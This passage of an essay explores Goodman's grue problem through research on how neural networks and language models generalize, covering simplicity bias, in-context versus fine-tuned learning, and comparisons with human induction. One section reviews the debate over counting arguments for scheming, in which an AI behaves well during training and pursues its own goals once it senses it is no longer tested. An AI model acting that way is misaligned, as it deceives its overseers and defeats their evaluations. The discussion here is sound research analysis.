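Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, used the same design on GPT-4 with strings of bits. One rule copied the first bit and the other took the majority of three chosen bits. For example, if the three are the second, fourth and fifth, both rules give 1 for 10011, but for 00011 the first-bit rule gives 0 and the majority rule gives 1. Across 50 prompts for each setting, GPT-4 mostly followed the first-bit rule when the examples were ambiguous. When the examples fit only the majority rule, its answers matched that rule more often. This shows that GPT-4 could pick up the more complex rule to some extent, which the results on implication leave in doubt.

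GPT-4's preference might reflect simplicity or familiarity, and nobody outside OpenAI can check what it was trained on. Deora and colleagues therefore trained small transformers, the same general type of network, on sequences they generated themselves. In some sequences the next symbol depended only on the current one, and in others it depended on the last three. The first kind is a special case of the second, so a sequence of the first kind fits both descriptions. Networks trained on a mixture predicted the simpler sequences from the current symbol alone, even when those sequences made up only a tenth of the training data. Networks trained only on the complex kind kept using the last three symbols even when one would have been enough. In this setting, at least, the preference for simplicity came from training that included simple sequences.

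A more recent comparison reveals less about which rule models prefer. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) gave models with 30 billion and 235 billion adjustable weights two, four or eight examples, which were either ambiguous or chosen to identify one rule. Accuracy was consistently higher with the identifying examples, and the gap generally grew with the number of examples. But the researchers scored answers only against the intended rule, so a wrong answer to an ambiguous prompt might mean that the model had adopted a rival rule or that it had learned nothing.

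A model that scores well against the right rule may still be unable to state it. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, gave four open models 100 or 200 examples, enough to rule out all but one of the permitted rules. A typical rule required certain attributes of an item to be low, medium or high. The models often predicted new cases accurately, but when they had to state the rule, they tended to include irrelevant attributes and allow too many levels. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) reports a similar excess in small worlds described with invented words. In one of them, every dropant is a gomper, and the observations support "every gomper is rainy". A model gave that answer and then added "every dropant is rainy", which already follows from it. Asking a model which rule it is using therefore cannot replace testing it on disambiguating items.

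### Learning from a prompt and learning by fine-tuning

A model may also generalize differently from the same examples when it is fine-tuned on them than when they appear in its prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares the two using Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one dataset, each statement gave a fictional celebrity's name followed by a description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. The model was nearly always right with the whole dataset in its prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning on the same statements, because it chose names that had appeared as completions in training. The prompt's advantage was smaller on other datasets, and the fine-tuned model did better than chance on reversed questions when the facts belonged to a larger connected structure.

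Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods more generally. They used each method to teach artificial languages to 18 open models, with between one and 1,024 example strings, and then measured how improbable the same new strings were under each model. The two sets of measurements were positively correlated, but the correlation was always below 0.8 and tended to fall as the number of examples grew. The methods therefore gave similar results while a model had only partly learned a language, and diverged as it learned more.

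A model can have different generalization preferences depending on how it learns, so a result from prompts may not hold after fine-tuning.

### Both rules are usually natural ones

These experiments have a more serious limitation for Goodman's question. The researchers chose both rules, and they nearly always chose rules that people already find natural. Sentiment, topic, length and punctuation are all projectible predicates. A choice between two of them can show which one a model prefers, but not whether the model would prefer either to a predicate like grue. Si and colleagues acknowledge that they worked from a hand-picked list of features.

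Rivals missing from such a list are easy to construct. One is the rule "label by sentiment in reviews written before 2030, and by topic in later ones". It fits all 16 examples in every ambiguous prompt that Si and colleagues made from reviews. It also fits the results. Every review in the test was written before 2030, so a model that agreed with sentiment on all 1,200 disambiguating items would agree with this rule on all of them too.

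The preference for simplicity that Deora and colleagues found does not settle in advance which rule a model will take from ambiguous examples. They explain it by noting that a flexible family of rules spreads its probability over many possible datasets, and so gives less to any particular dataset that a simpler family could also have produced. For example, "all emeralds are green" might compete with a family of 1,000 equally likely grue-like rules, in which the change to blue comes at the first emerald, the second, and so on up to the thousandth. Five hundred green emeralds rule out half of the family, so its total probability halves relative to that of the green rule. But each of the 500 surviving rules is as probable relative to the green rule as it was before. The green emeralds can therefore make change in general look less likely, but they do not count against any particular change that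 is still to come.

Two studies come closer to testing unnatural rules. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) drew its rules at random from the 78,786 that a certain kind of three-state machine can follow, so nobody's sense of what is natural influenced the choice. Language models did worse on these tasks than simple programs that only match short runs of symbols. This is some evidence that learning from prompts works less well on rules people would not have chosen, at least for models available in early 2025. But the study again scored models on finding one intended rule, and a random rule need not change at an arbitrary point.

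*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* defines quus and tests whether models can add numbers with more digits than those in their training. The models are nearly perfect within the training range, and their accuracy drops sharply beyond it. The paper describes this as what the plus/quus problem predicts. But failing at long sums is different from following quus, which would mean answering 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. The paper does not score the models' answers against that rule or any similar one.

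As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have given a language model ambiguous examples and scored its answers against a grue-like rule, such as a label that flips after a date, position or threshold. A model would probably expect the next emerald to be green, and researchers may think this is too obvious to test. It is less obvious how much probability the model would leave for a change, or whether its preference would hold if the vocabulary were different.

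### A fair test of a grue-like rule

The familiar version of the puzzle would make a poor test, because language models have very probably been trained on texts about it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) uses emeralds to explain grue to machine learning researchers, and Scorzato also goes through the example; both texts are freely available online. Given a prompt about emeralds and a cut-off date, a model might repeat what such texts say about the next emerald, or it might follow the puzzle's definition and answer "blue". Neither response would show how the model generalizes from the examples alone.

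A better test could use numbered stones and invented words. Every stone is either velb or morn, and a machine stamps each one "dax" or "fep". The prompt states two rules, in random order, and says that the machine follows one of them:

- **Constant rule:** velb stones get "dax" and morn stones get "fep".
- **Switching rule:** the same up to stone 40, but from stone 41 onwards velb stones get "fep" and morn stones get "dax".

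All the examples come from the first 40 stones, and the items that distinguish the two rules come later. The examples include two kinds of stone because, if they all had the label "dax", a model could appear to favour the constant rule just by repeating that label. The test should also include a few stones from the first 40 that weren't used as examples, to check that the model has learned the pattern both rules share. The switch point should vary from prompt to prompt, so that the results don't depend on the number 40.

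The main condition needs three others for comparison:

| Condition | What changes in the prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Visible switch | Examples from both sides of stone 40 show the labels swapping | Whether the model can learn and apply a switch |
| Expected switch | The prompt says that someone reversed the machine's settings after stone 40 | Whether the model predicts a switch when it has a reason to |
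| Changed vocabulary | The examples use words whose meaning changes at stone 41 | Whether the preference depends on the encoding |

The visible switch checks whether a model can apply a switch at all, just as the prompts that only the majority rule could explain checked whether GPT-4 could apply that rule. If a model cannot apply a switch, its preference for the constant rule means little. Models can apply at least some conditional rules when the prompt states them. *Test, then Route* (2026) studied how three open models do this in six languages and found an internal stage that tests the condition before the model selects an answer.

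The expected switch matters because a switch is sometimes the right prediction. *The Problem Of Grue Isn't* (2015) gives the example of autumn leaves, for which a predicate meaning "green before a certain date and red after it" works well if the date is right. A model that always predicted constancy would be using a cruder rule than people do. The leaves would make a good additional item, though a model could answer from what it has read about autumn, a problem the invented machine avoids.

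The changed vocabulary adds Goodman's symmetry to the experiment. "Zib" means velb up to stone 40 and morn from stone 41 onwards, and "zob" means the reverse. The prompt explains both words and describes every stone as zib or zob. The switching rule is now the shorter one, because it can be stated as "zib stones get 'dax'". If a model still favours the constant rule, it has worked through the definitions and preferred constancy in the original features. If it changes to the switching rule, its preference depends on the words used in the examples. Half of the prompts should instead define velb and morn in terms of zib and zob.

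Invented words can also carry associations. According to Stanford's business school, GPT-3.5 overwhelmingly associated the made-up word "gricker" with green. Each invented word should therefore take each role equally often across prompts. The words should also be easy for models to process, since Ghosh and colleagues found that models learned worst from prompts with tokens they had barely seen in pretraining. Lampinen and colleagues generated nonsense words of four or five letters from plausible English sounds, and their models readily made inferences about these words in prompts. They also confirmed that models could only guess when they weren't given the relevant facts.

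A model that has read about grue could still recognize the puzzle when it is put in new words. The only sure remedy is to use a model that has never read about it. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes one that might qualify, GPT-1914, which was pretrained on text from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, well before Goodman's lecture. Fine-tuning a modern model on old books would not be a substitute, because the model would still have whatever it had learned about Goodman, even if its writing passed for old. The same study fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about two thousand passages from 1905 to 1914, and an automatic dating program placed its writing in the right period about as well as it placed GPT-1914's. GPT-1914 may be too weak to learn much from a prompt, in which case someone would have to train a larger model on text with the philosophy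 removed.

Experimenters should run the test both with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave models games with hidden rules and found that step-by-step reasoning can make them worse at working out the rules. Reasoning would also give a model more chance to recognize the puzzle.

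Finally, the experimenter should record the probability of each label, not only which label is more likely. A model might choose the constant rule every time and yet give the switching rule a probability of 1% in some prompts and 20% in others. Solomonoff's prior makes a change more probable at a position with a short description. If a model's probabilities follow a similar pattern, it should give a slightly higher probability to a change at stone 1,000 than at stone 1,037. The experimenter can test this with a prompt that does not mention a switch.

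## What networks prefer before they have seen human text

A language model that predicts the next emerald will be green may have learned this from its training text, because people who expect green emeralds wrote nearly all of it. To find out what the network itself contributes, researchers study networks that have not been trained on any text. A new network has random weights, but it still produces an output for every input, so it already computes some function. Random weights produce some functions far more often than others.

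### Sampling the prior over functions

Fix a network's design and draw all its weights at random. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that the resulting network computes the function f. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, estimated it for a network with seven bits of input, two layers of 40 units and one bit of output. Seven bits make 128 possible inputs, so each function amounts to a list of 128 answers. There are 2^128 such lists, or about 3 × 10^38, and the network can produce almost all of them. The method is simple:

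1. Draw a set of random weights.
2. Run the network on all 128 inputs and write down its answers as a string of 128 bits.
3. Repeat this up to ten billion times and count how often each string appears.

Some functions came up repeatedly in the ten billion draws, which would almost certainly not have happened if every function were equally likely. The estimated probabilities spanned the widest range that a sample of that size can reveal. Valle Pérez and colleagues put the full range at 39 orders of magnitude, but they extrapolated this figure from a curve that fits the more common functions.

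The common functions were the simple ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues scored each string by its Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when the string repeats earlier patterns, much as a file with many repeats compresses well. Every function with a high probability had a low score. They had predicted an upper limit of the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the estimated complexity and a and b are constants for the network. Since this is only an upper limit, a complex function must be rare, but a simple one may be rare too.

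### Does the prior explain generalization?

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. Any such set of examples is fitted by 2^64 functions, or about 2 × 10^19. A learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the test inputs. The trained networks did far better than that when the target function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex, which is consistent with the no free lunch theorems.

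This result alone does not show that the simplicity bias is responsible, because the networks might have some other helpful property. Mingard and colleagues therefore tried to weaken the bias without changing the rest of the design. They used ten-layer networks with tanh units, which squash any number into the range from −1 to 1, and varied the spread of the random starting weights. When the spread is large, each layer magnifies small differences between inputs, so two inputs that differ in one bit can get unrelated answers (the "chaotic regime"). Networks with a spread of 8 had a weaker simplicity bias than networks with a spread of 1 and made many more errors on simple targets, even though both had the same layers and fitted the same examples perfectly.

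The weaker bias in the chaotic networks still made the simplest functions about 10^25 times more probable than the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, and with a spread of 8, the probability of each function falls too slowly to offset that growth, so the network is more likely to start with a complex function. With a spread of 1, the probability of each function roughly halves with each extra bit, so the two effects cancel and the network is about equally likely to start at any level of complexity. The journal version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), treats this cancellation as a key to the success of neural networks.

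Larger starting weights also change how training proceeds, which could itself explain the drop in accuracy. Mingard and colleagues partly addressed this by multiplying the prior probability of each level of complexity by an estimate of how well functions at that level would fit the examples. The products matched the main trends in what training found, for both spreads of starting weights. Accuracy also fell when they pushed larger networks, trained on handwritten digits and photographs, into the chaotic regime. They could not test a much stronger bias because they found no way to produce one. These results are good evidence, at least for small networks, that the prior is a cause of generalization.

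The prior is not the only cause. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, asked how well a network would do if its weights were random except that they happened to fit every training example. Finding such weights by trial and error would take far too long, so they estimated the answer with a sampling method from statistical physics. They compared it with gradient descent, the standard training method. The task was to recognize handwritten digits, where guessing gives 10%. These are the results for the simplest of their three designs:

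| Training examples | Typical random network that fits them | Network trained by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

The middle column shows how much the design contributes without training. It is well above chance in every row, so most of the weight settings that fit the examples also give sensible answers on other inputs. But gradient descent did better, especially with few examples. Mingard and colleagues had cited evidence that gradient descent picks each function about as often as random sampling would. That claim looks too strong for small datasets, though the weights in Pakman and colleagues' networks could take only two values, and ordinary networks may behave differently.

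### Language models with random weights

Goldblum and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They repeatedly gave it new random weights and had it generate a sequence of ten 0s and 1s. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. The random models produced low-complexity sequences exponentially more often than high-complexity ones. They also predicted the next symbol of simple sequences better than chance. Pretrained GPT-2 preferred simple sequences more strongly, so training on text seems to reinforce a bias that is already there.

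What counts as simple for a transformer such as GPT-2 is a harder question. One candidate is low sensitivity. The sensitivity of a function at a given input is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped one at a time. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, compared three functions of a string of N bits:

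| Function | Answer | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | Whether the number of 1s is even | N at every input |
| First | The first bit | 1 at every input |
| Majority | Whether 1s outnumber 0s | 0 at most inputs |

By one theorem, a transformer with random weights almost surely has many inputs of sensitivity zero, meaning that changing any single bit leaves the output the same, once the strings are long enough. Parity has no such inputs, so the chance that random weights compute it for all lengths is zero. The number of functions of each kind doesn't explain this bias, because about 37% of all functions have no input of sensitivity zero. In experiments, the preference for low sensitivity survived training, and transformers failed to learn parity. However, the theorem is a poor guide to what transformers can do in practice, because it also rules out copying the first bit of a very long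 string, which they learn easily at moderate lengths.

A very short program can compute parity by counting the 1s and reporting whether the total is even. A bias that makes parity nearly impossible to learn therefore cannot be a general bias towards short programs. Nora Belrose, who studies how networks generalize, has written that she would be shocked if their simplicity bias had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. That may go too far, since Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability falls as its complexity rises on several measures, including Lempel-Ziv and sensitivity. But those measures are correlated, so we cannot tell from the small experiments which one the networks follow.

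Even measures based on sensitivity can rank the same rules differently. Deora and colleagues found that GPT-4 favours copying the first bit over taking the majority of three bits. Average sensitivity fits that preference, since it is 1 for the first-bit rule and 1.5 for the majority rule. But a quarter of inputs have zero sensitivity under the majority rule and none do under the first-bit rule, so by that measure the majority rule should be easier.

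Other work suggests that the bias towards simplicity is strong but not always helpful. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) surveys earlier results and reports that transformers have a stronger simplicity bias than LSTMs, an older kind of language network. It also reports that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP program that fits their training data. RASP is a programming language whose basic steps mirror those of a transformer. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes experiments in which this bias was so extreme that researchers could construct noisy datasets from which transformers failed to learn the underlying rule.

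Training can also pull a network away from a simple rule it already follows. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started with small networks that followed a rule exactly, such as writing equal numbers of a's and b's. Further training with the usual objectives moved the networks away from the exact rule and made their predictions worse. When the objective also penalized the length of the network's description, the exact rules were mostly preserved, sometimes in a shorter form. Gradient descent cannot use that objective, so Abudy and colleagues had to search by random mutation.

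The bias also depends on details that engineers choose. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained over 6,000 small transformers after replacing the activation function, the fixed curve that a unit applies to its input. They tuned the curves on one kind of data, then used them to train new models. They kept only 128 numbers from the tuning, but the tuned curves improved learning on all seven datasets. Curves tuned on mathematics questions generally made models worse at ordinary language and code. Engineers settled on today's standard designs largely because they work well on data people care about, so even a network with random weights reflects some human influence.

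### Counting arguments

Most of the rules that fit a set of examples are bad, but these results refute the common argument that a learner will therefore probably pick a bad one. That would follow if the learner chose among the rules with equal probability. Mingard and colleagues built a learner that does so, and it behaves nothing like a trained network.

A 2024 dispute about the goals of future AI systems centred on the same form of argument. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, had written a report on scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own goals later. One argument he considered is that a very wide range of goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, whereas only fairly specific goals would make it behave well without scheming. On this argument, there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, so training is more likely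 to produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope (2024) answered the counting argument with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A network in an earlier study learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of such numbers (counting those with leading zeros), and the number of functions that fit the 992 examples has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions get almost every other sum wrong. By the same logic, the network should have failed on new sums, but it generalized. An inability to represent the bad functions does not explain this, because other researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their examples almost perfectly and do no better than chance on new cases, with weights close to those of networks that generalize well.

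Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility equal probability when we have no reason to favour any. A later forum post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, uses Bertrand's paradox to show the problem. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random straight line from one point on the circle to another. The probability that this line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what we choose at random. It is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint.

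In his reply, Carlsmith conceded that his argument was not rigorous but thought it still deserved some weight. Suppose Bob ate out on Saturday in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, a Chinese restaurant is a reasonable guess. If we then learn that he recently went golfing, although the town has far more cinemas than golf courses, we can infer that he likes golf, but very little about his taste in food. Similarly, we can infer from the fact that networks generalize that training favours something. This counts against scheming only if we know what training favours and that schemers lack it.

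Belrose and Pope seem right about the strict version of the argument, and Carlsmith seems right about what remains. P(f) is also a count, but it counts weight settings rather than functions. Researchers can do this count for a network with 128 possible inputs, but nobody can yet do it for the goals of a large language model, so neither side can yet get the answer from the experiments.

The experiments also provide evidence mostly about functions with no pattern at all, which make up nearly all of the functions that fit. A schemer's behaviour would have a pattern, switching from one regular rule to another like grue or Ebtekar and colleagues' "saferous" behaviour. Belrose and Pope reply that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, and that a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. Their argument is reasonable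 given the evidence on sensitivity, but whether a cue is subtle depends on how the network represents it. If the network has a single strong internal signal for no longer being tested, the change in input is large.

### The same learner with two encodings

A very small example shows how much depends on representation. Let c be 1 for a green stone and 0 for a blue one. Let t be 0 for stones examined before some cut-off and 1 for the rest. Define

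g = c XOR t,

which is 1 when exactly one of c and t is 1. A stone with g = 1 is therefore grue. Now suppose that someone labels stones before the cut-off, giving each green stone a 1 and each blue stone a 0. The rules "the label is c" and "the label is g" both fit every example.

The learner is logistic regression, which is in effect a network with a single unit. It takes two inputs, x and t, and estimates the probability that the label is 1 as

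p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁x + w₂t + b))).

The weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b all start at zero. At each step, gradient descent changes w₂ by

−η Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) tᵢ,

where yᵢ is the label of example i and η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Every training example has tᵢ = 0, so the sum is zero and w₂ never moves. Meanwhile w₁ grows and b becomes negative, until the learner answers 1 when x is 1 and 0 when x is 0, whatever t is.

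What the learner predicts about later stones depends on whether we set x to c or to g:

| Stone after the cut-off | Inputs (c, t) | Answer | Inputs (g, t) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Blue | (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |

The learner projects green when given c and grue when given g, even though the training examples are identical in both cases. Before the cut-off g equals c, so a green stone appears as (1, 0) with the label 1, and a blue stone as (0, 0) with the label 0. The learner therefore ends up with the same weights both times, and the two cases differ only in what its later inputs mean.

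A single unit cannot compute XOR, so it cannot represent the rival rule, but the result is the same for a larger network that can represent both rules. Any learner, from logistic regression to the largest language model, will give the same answer to the input (1, 1) if it receives identical training data and, where it uses random starting weights, the same ones. That input is a green stone in one encoding and a blue stone in the other. A learner therefore has exactly the same tendency to project green in the first encoding as to project grue in the second.

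The measures of simplicity change with the encoding too. When the inputs are c and t, the green rule has a sensitivity of 1 and the grue rule has a sensitivity of 2, since flipping either bit changes its answer. When the inputs are g and t, the sensitivities are reversed. Lempel-Ziv complexity depends on the order in which we list the inputs. Suppose colour and t are two of the seven bits in Mingard and colleagues' experiments, and we list all 128 inputs in numerical order. If colour is the first bit and t the second, the green rule's answers form two blocks and the grue rule's form three. If we swap those two bits, the green rule's answers form four blocks and the grue rule's still form three. Both rules are among the simplest of the 2^128 functions, and the order of the bits affects which looks simpler.

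The numbers used to code a feature can change what the learner predicts, even though they don't change the facts about the stones. Suppose we code t as −1 before the cut-off and +1 after it, and leave c as 0 or 1. The weight w₂ now changes during training, because t is no longer zero, and it always equals −b. After the cut-off, w₂ and b cancel, leaving only w₁c. The learner still labels later green stones 1, but it gives blue ones a probability of exactly one half.

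### Do sensors and tokens settle the encoding?

Up to a point, the encodings that real sensors produce seem less arbitrary than these philosophical examples. A camera turns light into numbers by the same physical process before and after any cut-off, whereas a grue detector like Thorn and Schurz's would also need information about the time. So we can explain why an image network projects green without assuming that green is special to the network. Its input varies with colour and not with grueness, and it tends to extrapolate whatever stays constant in its input.

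Networks can cope with some very unnatural encodings. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each column into a pixel, and gave the resulting pictures to a network designed for photographs. The network generalized well even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated, so the encoding does not have to suit the learner closely. The result leaves open whether the encoding matters for grue, because each column stayed in the same pixel throughout. A grue-like encoding would have swapped two columns after the last training example, which no learner could have detected from the examples.

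The camera therefore answers the descriptive question better than it answers Goodman's, because our trust that it will keep working itself rests on past experience. The explanation is still useful because it replaces a puzzle about two words with a fact we can check about a device.

Language models take in text as pieces called tokens, which developers usually choose by counting which strings of letters are common in a large sample of text. A frequent word like "green" is likely to get its own token, while a rare word is more likely to be split into several. The list of tokens therefore contains a rough record of past use, which is close to what Goodman meant by entrenchment, before training begins. The choice of tokens also affects how easily a network learns. Teney and colleagues found that activation functions tuned for text split into single characters did not help at all on their other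 language datasets.

But a network with random weights does not know what any token means. If its starting values for all tokens come from the same distribution, exchanging two tokens makes no difference to its prior. Suppose that "green", "blue", "grue" and "bleen" are single tokens, that the cut-off falls after the fifth of ten stones, and that we score the record of those stones by Goldblum and colleagues' measure:

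| What the ten stones are like | Complexity in "green" and "blue" | Complexity in "grue" and "bleen" |
|---|---|---|
| All green | 1 | 10 |
| Five green, then five blue | 10 | 1 |

A randomly initialized GPT-2 favours the sequence with complexity 1 in either vocabulary. Given a record of the first five stones, it would lean towards "green" if all five entries were "green" and towards "grue" if all five were "grue". Its bias is towards repeating whichever word the writer of the record chose, and people who write about emeralds nearly always choose "green".

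## How closely models generalize as people do

A network with random weights treats the words "green" and "grue" as interchangeable, but a language model trained on human text does not. Researchers can compare how models and people generalize by giving both the same task. Models have come closest to people when the answer depends on how similar things are or on simple combinations of features, and have done worse when it depends on how somebody chose the examples. Most of these comparisons used models from 2022 to 2024, so the failures may not apply to current models.

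### Extending a property from one animal to another

Most people who learn that robins have sesamoid bones would expect sparrows to have them too, but would be much less sure about whales. Psychologists call this kind of inference property induction. It bears directly on Goodman's problem because it shows which categories people project from.

Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, tested eleven patterns of inductive reasoning that psychologists had described in 1990. Each question showed two arguments about an unnamed property and asked which was stronger. The 792 pairs of arguments were about mammals, birds and vehicles. They collected answers from 110 people, a late version of GPT-3 and the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

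GPT-4 agreed with people on the patterns that depend on similarity and on levels of category. For example, both treated a fact about cats as better support for a conclusion about lions than for one about giraffes, and facts about two birds as better support for a conclusion about all birds than for one about all animals. GPT-3 reliably matched people only in treating arguments with more examples as stronger, and otherwise often seemed to respond to the order of the arguments. Han and colleagues tried four prompts on GPT-4 and reported the one that best reproduced the expected patterns, so the results may overstate how human-like GPT-4 usually was.

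GPT-4's clear failure was on arguments that become weaker when a fact is added. People told that flies have some property think bees may well have it too, but they are less confident if told that orangutans also have it, because the property no longer looks specific to insects. Six sets of arguments tested this pattern, which psychologists call non-monotonicity. People favoured the shorter argument in five sets and had no clear preference in the sixth. GPT-4 favoured the shorter argument in only one set, had no clear preference in two, and preferred the longer argument in the other three. In its written explanations, it often relied on the idea that more examples should strengthen a conclusion.

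Han and colleagues suggest that people assume the facts come from someone who is trying to help. A helpful speaker trying to support a claim about bees would mention other insects, so mentioning an orangutan is evidence that the property follows some other pattern. If the facts had come from a random survey of animals, GPT-4's preference would be reasonable, since each further animal with the property would make it look more widespread. GPT-4's preference seems not to reflect the assumption that the facts were chosen to be helpful.

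A model that disagrees with people is not always wrong. The 1990 study found that people often think "robins have it, so all birds do" is a stronger argument than "robins have it, so ostriches do". This is a fallacy, because if all birds have it, ostriches do too. In the new study, GPT-4 significantly preferred the logically safer argument for mammals and birds, while people had no clear preference.

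Wording affects these inferences too. Children aged four and older extend a new property to an unfamiliar bear most readily when told that "all bears" have it, less readily when told that "bears" have it, and least readily when told that "some bears" have it. In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) repeated that experiment with models that accept images. Only two of the ten models passed preliminary tests of recognizing animals and understanding "all" and "some", but both showed the same order as children across the three wordings.

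### The size principle

Assumptions about how examples were chosen also matter in the number game, which the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum introduced in 1999. A computer program produces whole numbers up to 100 according to some rule, and players judge which other numbers it would produce. After seeing 2, 8, 16 and 64, most people would expect 32 and not 20, even though the examples fit both "even numbers" and "powers of two". A program that picked even numbers at random would be very unlikely to produce four powers of two in a row.

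The calculation behind this is short. Suppose a rule h covers |h| numbers, and the program picks from them at random, with repeats allowed. Any particular sequence of n examples that fits the rule then has a probability of (1/|h|)^n. A learner that follows the rules of probability multiplies this by the prior:

P(h | examples) ∝ P(h) × (1/|h|)^n.

Psychologists call this the size principle because it favours the smallest set that contains the examples, and does so more strongly with each new example.

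| Rule | Numbers it covers | Probability of producing 2, 8, 16, 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers up to 100 | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 |
| Powers of two up to 100, from 2 | 6 | 1 in 1,296 |
| 2, 8, 16, 64, 33 and 71 | 6 | 1 in 1,296 |
| 2, 8, 16 and 64 only | 4 | 1 in 256 |

The examples favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by (50/6)^4, or about 4,800 to 1. This explains why a person can become confident after only four examples, even if both rules seemed equally likely at first.

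The last two rows are gerrymandered, and the size principle does not exclude them. The set with 33 and 71 has exactly the same likelihood as "powers of two", and the set that contains only the four examples has a likelihood (6/4)^4, or about 5, times higher. Green emeralds left the ratio between green and grue unchanged, but here the examples favour a gerrymandered rule over the natural one, and only the prior can reverse that. A learner that gave the same prior weight to every set of numbers up to 100 would put the probability that the program can produce 32 at about 48%, exactly the same as for 33.

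In practice, researchers supply the prior by writing a list of rules. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard list of 33 rules, including "prime", "divisible by 5" and "ends in 3". Other versions add every unbroken range of numbers, such as 20 to 30. Sets like 2, 8, 16, 64, 33 and 71 are on neither list, so their prior is zero.

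The grue problem arises here in a working model of human induction. The model's success is good evidence that people give gerrymandered sets very little weight, which helps answer the descriptive question. But it can't explain why, because the researchers had already left those sets out.

### Models playing the number game

Padmanabhan and colleagues compared the answers of five language models, the newest from 2024, with existing answers from 606 people. For each of 146 sets of one to four example numbers, they asked the models whether the program that produced the examples would also produce each number up to 100. They then took the rules on a list that fit the examples and checked whether the answers best matched the smallest one.

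The more examples people saw, the more they favoured the smallest rule. With a plain prompt, most of the models did no better than a program that guesses or always answers yes. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, answered yes to 85% of the questions, while people answered yes to 24%. GPT-4o improved slightly once it had three or four examples.

GPT-4o could do the arithmetic. When the researchers asked it directly whether numbers were even, prime and so on, it was almost always right. They then used a prompt that listed the relevant properties of every number in the question, for example that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of two. With this prompt, GPT-4o favoured the smallest rule about as strongly as people did. The other four models improved less consistently.

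That prompt gave GPT-4o a list of natural properties to choose from, the same help that the Bayesian model gets from its prior. Agreement under those conditions shows that GPT-4o could choose sensibly among natural rules, but it is little evidence of which rules GPT-4o would consider on its own. A second, more informative prompt showed two worked answers that each named a property, but didn't list the properties of the new numbers. GPT-4o again moved towards the smallest rule, so it could apparently think of suitable rules once it had seen that the task called for them.

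In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave the same game to OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model trained to reason before it answers, and found the opposite error. After a single example such as 10, people accept some nearby numbers and some that share a property with it, such as other multiples of 5. The model accepted almost nothing but 10. With three or four examples, it found mathematical rules much as people do, but gave less weight than people to numbers that were merely close to the examples.

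To find out why, Bazigaran and Sohn removed parts of the Bayesian model and measured how far each version's predictions were from the answers, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

| Version of the Bayesian model | Distance from people | Distance from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, standard settings | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Full model, fitted to each | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| No size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
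| Uses only the most probable rule | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No prior, uses only the rule that best predicts the examples | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The version that fits o1-mini best is also the one that fits people worst. After the single example 10, a learner with no prior should choose the smallest set that contains it, the set containing only 10, and o1-mini did this. The same reasoning made the set 2, 8, 16 and 64 beat "powers of two". The fit to o1-mini is still loose, since a distance of 0.42 is large, and the model may have read the question more cautiously than people do.

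In the table, removing the size principle hardly changed the fit to people's answers, while removing the prior or the averaging over several rules made it far worse. These data are therefore stronger evidence that people have a prior than that they use the size principle.

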